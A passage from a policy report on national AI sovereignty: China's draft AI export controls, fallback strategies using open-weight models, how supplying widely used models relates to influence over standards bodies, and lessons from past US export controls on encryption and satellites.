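China proposed formal rules on 16 October, in a draft revision of its catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with permission or not at all. The draft would add 40 entries, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 of the additions as bans and 26 as restrictions. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure, though few foreign customers would have been offered such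 systems anyway.

The rules on ordinary models matter more to foreign users. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. In practice, the draft would treat users differently depending on how they got the model:

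- A Brazilian company that sends requests to Kimi over the internet would be unaffected.
- So would a ministry that runs Kimi weights it downloaded in November.
- A government that wanted a Chinese company to install a closed model in its own data centre might need Beijing's permission.
- The next open-weight model might need a licence before its developer could publish it, if it contained restricted technology that was not already public.

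The last case is a concern for anyone who relies on Chinese models as a fallback, because officials could refuse or delay even a simplified licence.

The catalogue is only a draft, but exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. Officials quoted in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) also stressed China's commitment to openness.

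China's draft export catalogue would leave remote use open, as the American rule of January 2025 did but the June 2026 order did not. As written, it therefore threatens foreign users of hosted models less than American law does. But remote use would be exempt only from this catalogue. The Chinese government could still tell a Chinese company to drop a customer, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest it might restrict access if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

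Washington could also make it harder for allies to rely on Chinese models. In July it considered restricting the use of Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and companies to defend access to them, and a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta also defended open-weight models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Even without a ban, the United States can require countries to distance themselves from China as a condition of access to its technology, as it did with the Emirates. An ally that prepares to fall back on Chinese models might therefore make the United States more likely to cut it off.

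### What it takes to train a frontier model

A country could avoid both suppliers by training its own model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the leading companies train on clusters of about 100,000 advanced chips, which cost $3 billion to $5 billion and need 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, uses about 5 megawatts. New power and cooling equipment can take years to arrive. Research staff account for a quarter to half of development costs, and few countries have enough people who can do the work.

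A country that trained its own frontier model would have to keep training new ones to stay current. The cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and by 3.5 each year since 2020. If that trend continues, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At these rates, a government that spent $1 billion that year and kept pace for two more would spend between $9 billion and $17 billion in total on training runs alone. Shortages of power and money may be slowing this growth, but the cost would still rise every year.

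A government can build models much more cheaply if it deliberately stays behind the frontier. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a frontier model costs $1 billion to train, a government with $100 million has to wait for the price to fall tenfold, which takes about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. Improvements in chips would shorten the wait.

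For $100 million, the government might get a model roughly two years behind the frontier, while Kimi is three months behind and free to download. Performance is therefore a poor reason to train a sovereign model from scratch. Better reasons are control over the training data, good support for a neglected language, and keeping a team that could do more if Chinese and American companies stopped publishing weights.

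### American chips in sovereign data centres

Most countries would train or run their models on American technology. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the CNAS index, in which about 70 percent of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners are American. The EU's planned AI centres would import their chips and pay about twice the American price for industrial electricity. No country other than the United States and China is close to building frontier models independently, and even those two rely on other countries for parts of the chip supply chain.

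The effect of a US restriction still depends on which layer is American. When the June order arrived, customers who used Anthropic's models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else. Under a chip export ban, the chips a country had already bought would keep running, but it couldn't buy more, and its data centre would fall behind over several years. That is a serious problem, but the government would have time to respond.

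A national data centre is less secure if its operator is American, because Washington can give the operator orders. Governments that want a fallback in case they are cut off should therefore worry about who operates the machines and holds the model weights before they worry about who made the chips.

### A layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that full sovereignty is out of reach for all but a handful of states, and that most do not need it. They argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, that another government can revoke this access within days, and that a country should therefore combine several partial protections. They recommend six:

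| Layer | What a government would do | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantees | Seek published criteria for restrictions, consultation in advance, exemptions for allies and remedies | The supplier's government could break its promise |
| Running models locally | Build data centres for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Open-weight fallback | Store the weights at home and practise switching to them | Developers may stop publishing new versions |
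| Regional pooling | Share computing power with other countries | Partners have to agree on who gets priority |
| Talent | Train people to test, adapt and run models, and give them reasons to stay | Skilled people may leave anyway |
| Basic cyber resilience | Patch software, protect passwords and monitor networks | Does not replace a lost model |

They advise important organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. Today that would usually mean one American and one Chinese supplier. Many American allies would refuse this for security reasons, and using two American suppliers would give little protection against an order that covered both.

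Negotiated guarantees are the layer Woodward and Rogoyski seem least sure about. They want governments to seek them, but also write that "assurances are never fully credible". The two views are compatible if a guarantee mainly gives governments time to switch. Thirty days' notice of a cut-off would be valuable to a ministry that had a fallback ready, but nearly useless without one.

Improving basic security is their cheapest recommendation and perhaps their best supported. The AI-run attacks observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They judge that a country with little money would almost certainly get more protection today from fixing these weaknesses than from training a model.

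They also answer three objections. The first is that export controls on software always leak, and they reply that a country could still spend months or years without the best models. The second is that older models would stay useful for longer if AI progress levelled off, which they think it would be unwise to plan on. The third is that the June order may be a one-off, and they reply that governments tend to reuse tools they have tried. Washington has not repeated the order, so this objection still has some force. They acknowledge that they are generalising from a single case and that much of their evidence on AI-run attacks comes from one company, Anthropic.

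Since August, Kimi K3.1 Pro has made open-weight models a stronger fallback than the paper assumed, and China's draft catalogue has made the supply of future versions less certain. Both changes are reasons to store good weights now.

### Which work needs the newest model?

Whether partners have anywhere else to go depends on what they want to do.

| Task | Is a model a few months behind good enough? |
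|---|---|
| Translating and summarising documents | Yes |
| Coding and office tasks that take a person less than eight hours | Usually |
| Sorting security alerts, ranking patches and reviewing code | Mostly |
| Chip design, biology and financial trading | Often not, if competitors have the newest model |
| Finding unknown flaws in critical software | Not if attackers have something better |

Mozilla found in September that open and closed models could both do work that takes eight hours. The underlying measure only requires a model to succeed half the time, so a ministry would have to check the results from either kind of model.

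The best model is not worth its price for much of this work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Their test covers the fields where frontier models are most valuable, including chip design, biology and trading, and deliberately leaves out government. That choice reflects their judgement rather than a finding, but it suggests that a typical ministry could lose access to the newest model without much harm.

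Cyber defence is different because the defender is competing with an attacker. In July, Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which models tried to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times.

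By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three newer simulated networks, according to AISI. A country shut out of Mythos 5 in June would have waited about five months for a comparable model that nobody could take away.

Those five months can matter a great deal. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's selected partners used their early access to the first Mythos model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Other countries benefit when the partners fix widely used programs. But a Polish power company also has its own software, which perhaps nobody has searched for flaws. When an open-weight model of similar strength arrives, the company and its attackers can start searching at the same time.

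For a foreign defender, though, the practical gap may be smaller than the July test results suggest. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards for those tests, but the Polish company would get the filtered public version. An unfiltered Chinese model could be more useful to the company than a stronger American model that refuses to help.

Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI already finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them, so finding flaws may not be the hardest part of the job. The main thing Washington can offer a trusted partner in cyber defence is a head start of perhaps four to seven months, which would be of little use to a partner that takes a year to install patches.

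## Does supplying widely used models give a country influence over standards?

Supplying a widely used model gives a country influence over standards only if something connects use of the model to the rules. A ministry that replaces an American model with a Chinese one hasn't agreed to any Chinese rules, and its government can still vote against Chinese proposals in a standards committee. Five connections are plausible: interfaces that developers build on, safety tests that others copy, rules that providers build into their models, work in formal standards bodies, and laws that companies must obey to sell in a large market. A country can pass laws and win committee posts without supplying any models, so supplying popular models should help most with interfaces, tests and built-in rules.

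### Interfaces and protocols

The format in which programs send requests to OpenAI's models is probably the clearest example in AI of a standard that spread because of a supplier's position. Developers write their software for the first model they use, and later suppliers copy that model's request format so that those customers can switch without rewriting much. OpenAI's format spread this way after ChatGPT made the company's models the obvious ones to build on. DeepSeek and many other rivals now accept requests in that format, although no standards body imposed it.

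The format has given the United States little influence over anything else. It covers how to send text and settings to a model, not what the model may answer or who may use it. It also makes American models easier to replace.

AI agents need more elaborate standards because they have to identify themselves, find other agents and use outside tools. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), from the office of a European standards expert posted to China, lists nine guidance documents on agents that China is preparing. Seven cover how agents connect, including identity codes and tool use, and officials may later turn them into national standards, possibly mandatory ones. Beijing could require these protocols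 at home, but Chinese companies would have to persuade developers abroad who already use American protocols to adopt them.

Open-weight models can also spread engineering practices. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, credits DeepSeek's R1 with popularising two techniques that are now standard in frontier models: running only the relevant parts of a large model for each token, and having the model reason in steps before it answers. Luong, who wrote for a US congressional commission on China, warns that American companies risk losing the ability to set technical standards and norms. The spread of these techniques isn't enough to show that, because copying DeepSeek's architecture doesn't bind a developer to any Chinese rule.

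### Safety tests and thresholds

Developers of the most capable models usually encounter new dangers first, so they often design the first tests for those dangers, and a regulator short of time may adopt them. The EU's 2025 code of practice, for example, calls for companies to write a safety framework and set risk thresholds in advance, much as several American developers were already doing voluntarily. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable, as long as its threshold is measurable, so a threshold chosen by an American company can become part of how it complies with European law.

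The code also lets a company skip outside evaluation if it shows that its new model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. To make that comparison, the company needs details such as the older model's architecture, which it will usually have only for its own models and for open-weight ones. A compliant open-weight model could therefore become a standard reference for the rest of the industry. Chinese developers release many of the strongest candidates for this role, but at the start of 2026 neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had signed the code.

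Other countries may also copy a test from a country that has no frontier models. In October 2025 China published a national standard for assessing AI risk management. SESEC reports that the standard's description of the process draws on ISO/IEC 23894. Records from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the international committee for information technology standards, list a German expert, Peter Deussen, as the editor of that international standard. An editor cannot dictate a standard, and the Chinese committee added its own scoring system. Still, German expertise probably had some effect on the Chinese standard, although Germany supplies no frontier model.

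### Terms of use and licences

The host of a model can apply its rules to every user in the world. The cybersecurity filter that Anthropic added for US officials after the June order applied to everyone in Poland who used Fable 5, although no Polish institution had agreed to it. But such rules bind customers only while they keep using the model, and strict rules give them a reason to leave.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can attach a licence, but it cannot see what people do with their copies. Chinese licences have also become looser, and recent ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot put almost no limits on how people use the models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba limited some versions of its 2024 Qwen model to research and that DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. In 2025 both companies released better models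 under licences that let anyone use, change and redistribute them. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 added one condition, that businesses with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue credit the model.

Developers who release open models give up control over them but reach more users. By March 2026 people had published more than 100,000 models adapted from Qwen, according to Luong. Many of these people have probably also shared tools and advice, which makes Qwen easier for other developers to build on. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) describe open models as a source of soft power for both the United States and China, and they want Washington to encourage permissive licences. But a company can be popular with foreign engineers without its government gaining any say in their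 countries' laws.

### Do Chinese content rules survive adaptation?

Chinese models carry some official rules abroad, at least at first. Chinese law requires public AI services to reflect "core socialist values". *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes TC260-003, a technical standard that puts this requirement into practice. Developers must sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 percent of them contain "illegal and negative" information. They must also suspend users who repeatedly try to get forbidden answers.

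A provider can suspend users only on a hosted service, and much of the censorship also happens there. In DeepSeek's app, users could watch R1 reason about a sensitive question before it deleted its reasoning and declined to answer. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that running the model locally avoids most of this censorship, though some biases seem to come from training and are hard to remove.

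Slanted answers are more common than refusals. Researchers at the University of Southern California gave R1 more than 600 questions on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The model did not answer fewer than 2 percent of them, or about a dozen. The researchers also compared its reasoning with its final answers, and in over 11 percent of cases the answer did not match the reasoning or the question. This comparison would miss any bias already in the reasoning, so the true share of slanted answers could be higher. The China Media Project, an American research group, got Alibaba's Qwen3 to list the points it would follow when describing China's international reputation. One was "Avoid any negative or critical statements".

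Further training can remove at least some of this. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity published a version that it said it had modified to remove political censorship and pro-Beijing bias. Wong and Fedasiuk write that models still reflect their approved training data after researchers strip out the basic filters. Both could be right, because Perplexity changed the model's weights, which removing a filter does not do. Adapting a Chinese model therefore often removes its refusals, but the slant may remain unless the developer works to remove it. There seems to be little evidence on models that governments have adapted, such as Singapore's, although those matter most for a country's institutions.

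The effect of any remaining slant depends on what people use the model for. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that companies' customers are more likely to ask about a missing order than about Taiwan. Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago thinks this view is short-sighted, because censorship changes the training data as a whole and could distort answers on other subjects. ChinaFile cites no measurement of that wider effect. Even a heavily slanted chatbot would change a country's AI rules only if it first changed what officials want.

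### Experts, proposals and votes

The main international committee for formal AI standards is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Countries take part through their national standards bodies, and each has one vote, according to a slide presentation by the committee's chair (Diab, *AI Overview ISO SC42*). In October 2023 the committee had 37 voting members and 23 observers (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Chair Summary of Plenary Outcomes*, 2024), so even the country with the most popular model would have had only one of 37 votes.

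Members first hold a twelve-week ballot on whether to start work on a standard. If they approve the project, an editor and a working group write the text, often over about three years, and members vote again before publication. A country that sends skilled people to do the writing can therefore have much more influence than its single vote gives it.

Americans hold the top posts in SC 42. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute as the committee's secretariat and Wael Diab, an American, as its chair until the end of 2027. The institute also nominated the person who will chair the parent committee from 2027 to 2029, according to the Japanese Standards Association's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026).

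China's role has grown one level down, in the working groups. SESEC counts more than 100 Chinese experts in SC 42, who have led work on six published standards and are leading work on five more. An American led the working group on data in November 2024, but a Chinese expert led it by December 2025. The table combines SESEC's report with the committee's list of officers and the appointments in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). It assumes that people appointed for 2025 to 2027 stayed in their posts.

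| Posts in SC 42 | China | United States | Europe | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair and secretariat | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaders of the five main working groups, November 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Leaders of the same groups, December 2025 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Editors reappointed in October 2024, by project | 2 | 2 | 11 | 12 |

Europeans held 11 of the 27 editing jobs listed, a far larger share than Europe has of frontier models. The list leaves out new appointments, so the count is incomplete.

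The pattern is similar across ISO and IEC as a whole. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), from the United States Studies Centre in Australia, found that China had become the most active participant, while American engagement had levelled off or fallen. China's rise mostly matched its growth in wealth and innovation, and European countries held more posts than their innovation would predict. The centre saw no sign yet that any country had taken control of the standards process.

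China's national AI standards committee aims to turn Chinese standards into international ones and take more leadership roles, according to a SESEC newsletter (2025). Wong and Fedasiuk report that China filed 505 proposals with ISO and IEC in 2025, many of them related to AI and the internet. They acknowledge debate over whether such numbers reflect real technical strength or an effort to maximise volume.

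Another venue is the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, where governments hold the votes. According to SESEC, Chinese experts represent ISO and IEC's information technology committee in dealings with the ITU's standards arm. When the ISO and IEC committee met in Chengdu in November 2025, China had 29 of just over 100 delegates and won leadership of a new group on chips modelled on the brain. Hosting the meeting probably helped China bring so many people.

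Staff from the cloud division of Alibaba, which supplies the popular Qwen models, are helping to write an international standard on the risks of generative AI, a project China leads in SC 42. They got this role as experts in a Chinese delegation, and there is no sign that Qwen's use abroad helped them get it. The same staff are drafting a Chinese standard on the subject. They are borrowing the international document's framework, but told Chinese colleagues that its technical specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable in China.

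### Who writes Europe's standards?

Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. It writes the technical standards that support the EU AI Act. If the EU cites one of these standards in its *Official Journal*, companies that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

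SC 42's standards do not have this effect on their own, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains. This applies even to ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard to which companies can already be certified. JTC 21 can adopt international texts directly, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025). A standard led by Chinese or American experts could therefore become part of the EU's system, but only with European approval.

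Foreign companies also have representatives on the European committee. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. All four people from Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

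Companies can gain influence by offering their internal policies as the first draft when a working group has nothing written yet. Companies with offices in several countries can also join several national delegations. One anonymous expert saw people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, and later learned that they all had the same line manager.

The group found members through their online profiles. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee at more than 300 experts, so the sample covers less than half of it and may not be typical. The European Ombudsman has opened an inquiry after a complaint that the committee's work was neither transparent nor balanced.

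Having a popular model doesn't seem to explain which companies have the most seats. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees in the sample, though IBM has no leading frontier model. Money, European offices and decades of experience with standards probably matter more.

The EU can also limit foreign influence by choosing who writes a standard. It left ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, out of its request for AI Act standards, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had gained the most influence there.

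### Laws that come with a large market

The EU has written binding rules for frontier models, although European companies make few such models. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 to any company that puts one on the EU market, wherever it is based. Companies have extra safety duties for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Act's code of practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but both still have to obey the Act.

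A company that wants European customers has to meet European requirements. Once it has done the tests and paperwork, it may find it cheaper to use the same process worldwide. This is often called the Brussels effect, and it depends on how many customers a government's market has rather than how many models its companies supply.

A company can avoid European rules by not offering its products in Europe. Wong and Fedasiuk note that Apple delayed several AI features in the EU, and Meta held back its Llama models, because of another European law, the Digital Markets Act. American restrictions could have a similar effect. If the US government keeps a model from foreigners, the EU has no European sales to regulate, and its officials may not be able to test the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited about five months for access to Mythos. Conditional access could therefore reduce Europe's influence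 over the most capable models without increasing America's influence over European law.

If a Chinese developer with little business in Europe released open-weight models without complying with the Act, the EU could fine it or ban new releases, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

China also has a large market, and it requires companies to register public AI services and label AI-generated content. These rules put little direct pressure on the leading American companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. Wong and Fedasiuk worry more that other countries will copy the rules. An American company in a country that did so would have to build a separate version, leave the market or censor its answers, while Chinese products would already comply.

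### Have Chinese models won votes for Chinese proposals?

China gained its position in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 before its models were popular abroad. The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018, according to its *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). The six published standards that Chinese experts led all date from 2021 to 2024, before the release of R1. Foreign use of Chinese models therefore cannot explain most of that early progress.

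The public voting records reveal little, as the October 2024 meeting shows. SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on a new standard for describing machine-learning models, with a Chinese editor. The United States and Britain objected, and seven countries abstained: Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, South Korea, Luxembourg and Sweden. The project evidently passed the ballot, because SESEC listed it as under development a year later. At the same meeting the United States also objected to three projects with Indian editors, so its objection to the project with a Chinese editor may have had little to do with China.

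The minutes list the countries that objected or abstained, but not the ones in favour. Researchers would need the full results to test whether using Chinese models affects how a country votes. They could then compare countries' votes on Chinese-led projects before and after they adopted Chinese models, with countries that didn't adopt them as a control group. Without the control group, they might mistake the effect of friendly relations for the effect of the models, since a government on good terms with Beijing is more likely both to buy Chinese technology and to support Chinese proposals. The United States Studies Centre has urged standards bodies to publish more data on votes and proposals where they can.

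Heavy use of Chinese models has not been shown to win China votes on standards, but it is too early to rule out an effect. Most of the growth in use came after January 2025, and standards take years to write. A three-year project that began in mid-2025 would not produce a standard until 2028.

### Influence through dependence and infrastructure

Wong and Fedasiuk expect most of China's influence to come through infrastructure. In their account, a government buys a data centre from Huawei, takes advice from Chinese consultants and adopts Chinese-style rules because they suit the equipment it already has. Chinese products then sell more easily there, which makes the country more dependent on China. Wong and Fedasiuk count more than $22 billion of Chinese investment and contracts in digital infrastructure across 106 countries since 2017. China has also announced joint AI standards with Laos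 and Cambodia, and is helping to translate Chinese technical standards as a reference for Southeast Asia.

Open weights do not prevent this kind of dependence. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that Huawei sells DeepSeek's models through its cloud service in South Africa and other African countries. Moving a government's data and software to another cloud company is much harder than changing the model behind a chatbot.

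Supplying widely used models could plausibly give a country influence over standards, but there is little evidence that it does. Spread evenly, $22 billion comes to about $208 million per country over roughly nine years, which would rarely make a government dependent on China, though some countries received far more. Laos and Cambodia were already close to Beijing, so they might have agreed to joint standards without using any Chinese models. If dependence does affect standards, much of the influence would come from data centres, networks and advisers, and a supplier could run another country's open-weight model on the same machines.

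The theory would gain support if governments that bought Chinese systems began to require data checks like those in China's TC260-003, while similar neighbours with other suppliers did not. It would look weaker if heavy users of Chinese models based their laws on the EU AI Act.

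## What do earlier restrictions on technology exports show?

It is too early to know how the June order will affect alliances or standards. The effects have had decades to emerge for older American controls: the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc, limits on strong encryption, tighter rules for commercial satellites, and military control of the GPS navigation signal. The 2013 exposure of PRISM, a surveillance programme, also damaged trust in American technology, although nobody lost access to it.

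If restrictions backfire, we would expect foreign suppliers to have filled the gap in these cases, American companies to have lost market share, and the US government to have lost influence over standards. Some of these effects occurred, but rarely all three in the same case.

### CoCom: a list the allies agreed on

In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from communist countries. It started with seven members and had 17 by 1991. Members kept lists of embargoed weapons, nuclear equipment and "dual-use" industrial goods, such as computers, that had both civilian and military uses. A company that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country needed its government to request an exception, and any member could block the request.

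*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes an informal body with no treaty and no power to impose penalties. At first, members stayed because of American aid. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with the East was about $1.8 billion. US law later let Washington end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, though it never did. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, so the threat was much weaker, but the members stayed.

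They also changed the list as they argued over it. The list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 170 by August 1954, partly because European members wanted more trade. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States made about half of the requests for exceptions, probably because American companies led in computers, even though it had a reputation for wanting the strictest embargo.

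Countries outside CoCom could make some of the same goods. Sweden and Switzerland cooperated informally, and in the 1980s CoCom members began asking newly industrialised countries to adopt similar controls, including checks on re-exports and help with enforcement. The United States offered easier licences in return. Switzerland and Finland earned nearly all the available benefits, and South Korea signed an agreement in 1987. Offering access did help to spread American rules, though these covered exporting technology rather than using it. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) found the incentives weak, because CoCom as a whole offered no economic reward for cooperating and no real penalty for refusing.

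CoCom ended in 1994. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* judges its controls successful, but notes that the Soviet and Chinese economies were already largely isolated from the West. That made strategic goods easier to control than they are now.

CoCom's members kept their own access, so its history can't show how allies react to losing it. But it can be compared with the controls that the United States imposed alone for foreign-policy reasons in the same period. After visits to Europe, Asia and Canada, the National Academies concluded that these unilateral controls had seriously damaged America's reputation as a reliable trading partner. Having a say probably made allies more willing to accept controls. But unilateral controls also left foreign competitors free to make the sales, so resentment was not the only reason American companies suffered.

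### Encryption: foreign rivals, American standards

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the State Department controlled exports of most strong encryption as munitions, whether they went to allies or adversaries. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the government wanted to delay the spread of encryption that its intelligence agencies could not break and to monitor what companies were building.

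Companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 computer, which could have tried every key in 15 days. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so the same computer would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's own standard.

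Americans often ended up with the weaker encryption too. Netscape sold a web browser with strong encryption in American shops and offered a version with weaker, 40-bit encryption online. The online version became much more common in the United States because it was easier to get.

In 1996 the National Research Council found that US export controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. Foreign companies had not replaced the missing American products, because most customers wanted encryption built into ordinary office software and few foreign companies made such software. But encryption was not widely used in the United States either, so the controls were probably only part of the reason for its slow spread.

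The council could not work out how much business American companies had lost. The affected market was worth somewhere between several hundred million and many tens of billions of dollars a year. One difficulty was deciding what counted as a lost sale. If a foreign bank never asked an American company for a bid, the reason might have been the export rules or the price.

In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. They judged the foreign products comparable in quality, on average, to American ones. Several makers used the US export rules in their advertising, much as Z.ai used the Anthropic cut-off in 2026. An Estonian company promised full-strength encryption with no back doors, and a Finnish one pointed out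 that its products did not fall under the US rules.

Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is the best example of export controls backfiring. It offered stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and within about four years it had half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the controls had helped a foreign rival enter a much larger business than encryption.

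The product count is weaker evidence than Brokat's rise. The survey counted products rather than sales, and an industry-backed group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of it. The internet was also growing quickly, so demand for encryption would have grown under any export rules.

In January 2000, the US government relented and let companies sell almost any encryption product, after a technical review, to private customers outside embargoed countries. In October it also dropped a 30-day wait for exports to the EU's 15 members and eight other countries, including Poland. About 25 years later, the diffusion rule put Poland in the middle tier. The National Research Council had warned that ending the encryption controls would not by itself win foreign markets.

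American influence over encryption standards survived the dispute over export controls. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited designs for a new government standard, the Advanced Encryption Standard. Ten of the 15 candidates came from abroad, and the agency chose a Belgian design that became the usual choice worldwide. Export controls had not kept foreigners from mastering encryption, but foreign experts still submitted their designs to an American agency and let it pick the winner. It probably helped that the competition was open and the candidates were public.

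Allies also moved towards the American position on exports. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, could export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length until December 1998, when they agreed to a 64-bit limit. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) treats this as a sign that allies were following the United States. However, the bureau was defending its own policy, and the report also describes how the United States adjusted its rules in 2000 to fit new European ones.

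### Satellites: a fall and a recovery

In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying an American-built satellite. American companies allegedly helped find the cause of that failure and an earlier one, and members of Congress feared that the companies' advice had improved China's missiles. Congress put commercial satellites back on the munitions list from March 1999, so allied customers also had to deal with the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

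European manufacturers saw an opportunity, and in 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began to market "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no American parts. The buyer would need no American licence and could launch the satellite on a cheap Chinese rocket.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. The bureau also surveyed 995 organisations that exported space products or services. About a third said export controls had cost them sales between 2009 and 2012, and their estimates totalled $988 million to $2 billion. Most lost less than $2 million each.

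Some of the damage came from confusion. One company refused to sell magnets to a Canadian maker of satellite parts because it couldn't tell whether the rules covered them. Another told the bureau, "We are the supplier of last choice," and said allied customers would do everything possible to avoid ITAR.

Industry figures were higher. The Space Review, relying partly on talks with executives, put manufacturers' losses since 1999 at $2.5 billion to $6 billion. Breaking Defense quotes an Aerospace Industries Association estimate of $21 billion between 1999 and 2009. These estimates come from people who wanted looser rules, and their wide range suggests that nobody had a reliable way to measure the losses.

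Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, disputes that the rules caused the decline. The American share had nearly recovered by 2009 and reached a record 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. Official studies missed the recovery because they kept repeating figures that ended in the mid-2000s. The low years also followed the dot-com crash, when the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt and Teledesic cancelled a large constellation. A slump among American customers would have hurt American manufacturers most.

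The delay between order and launch complicates both arguments. The industry records revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order. Most satellites launched in 1996–98 were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied, so looser rules cannot explain the high share in those years. But orders lost in 1999 would start to reduce recorded revenue around 2002, when the share was low. Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) gives 61 percent for 2000 and 41 percent for 2005, which fits that delay. The export rules and the crash could each have caused the fall, and the market-share figures cannot separate their effects. The recovery is harder to reconcile with lasting harm, because customers ordered the satellites launched then while the strict rules applied.

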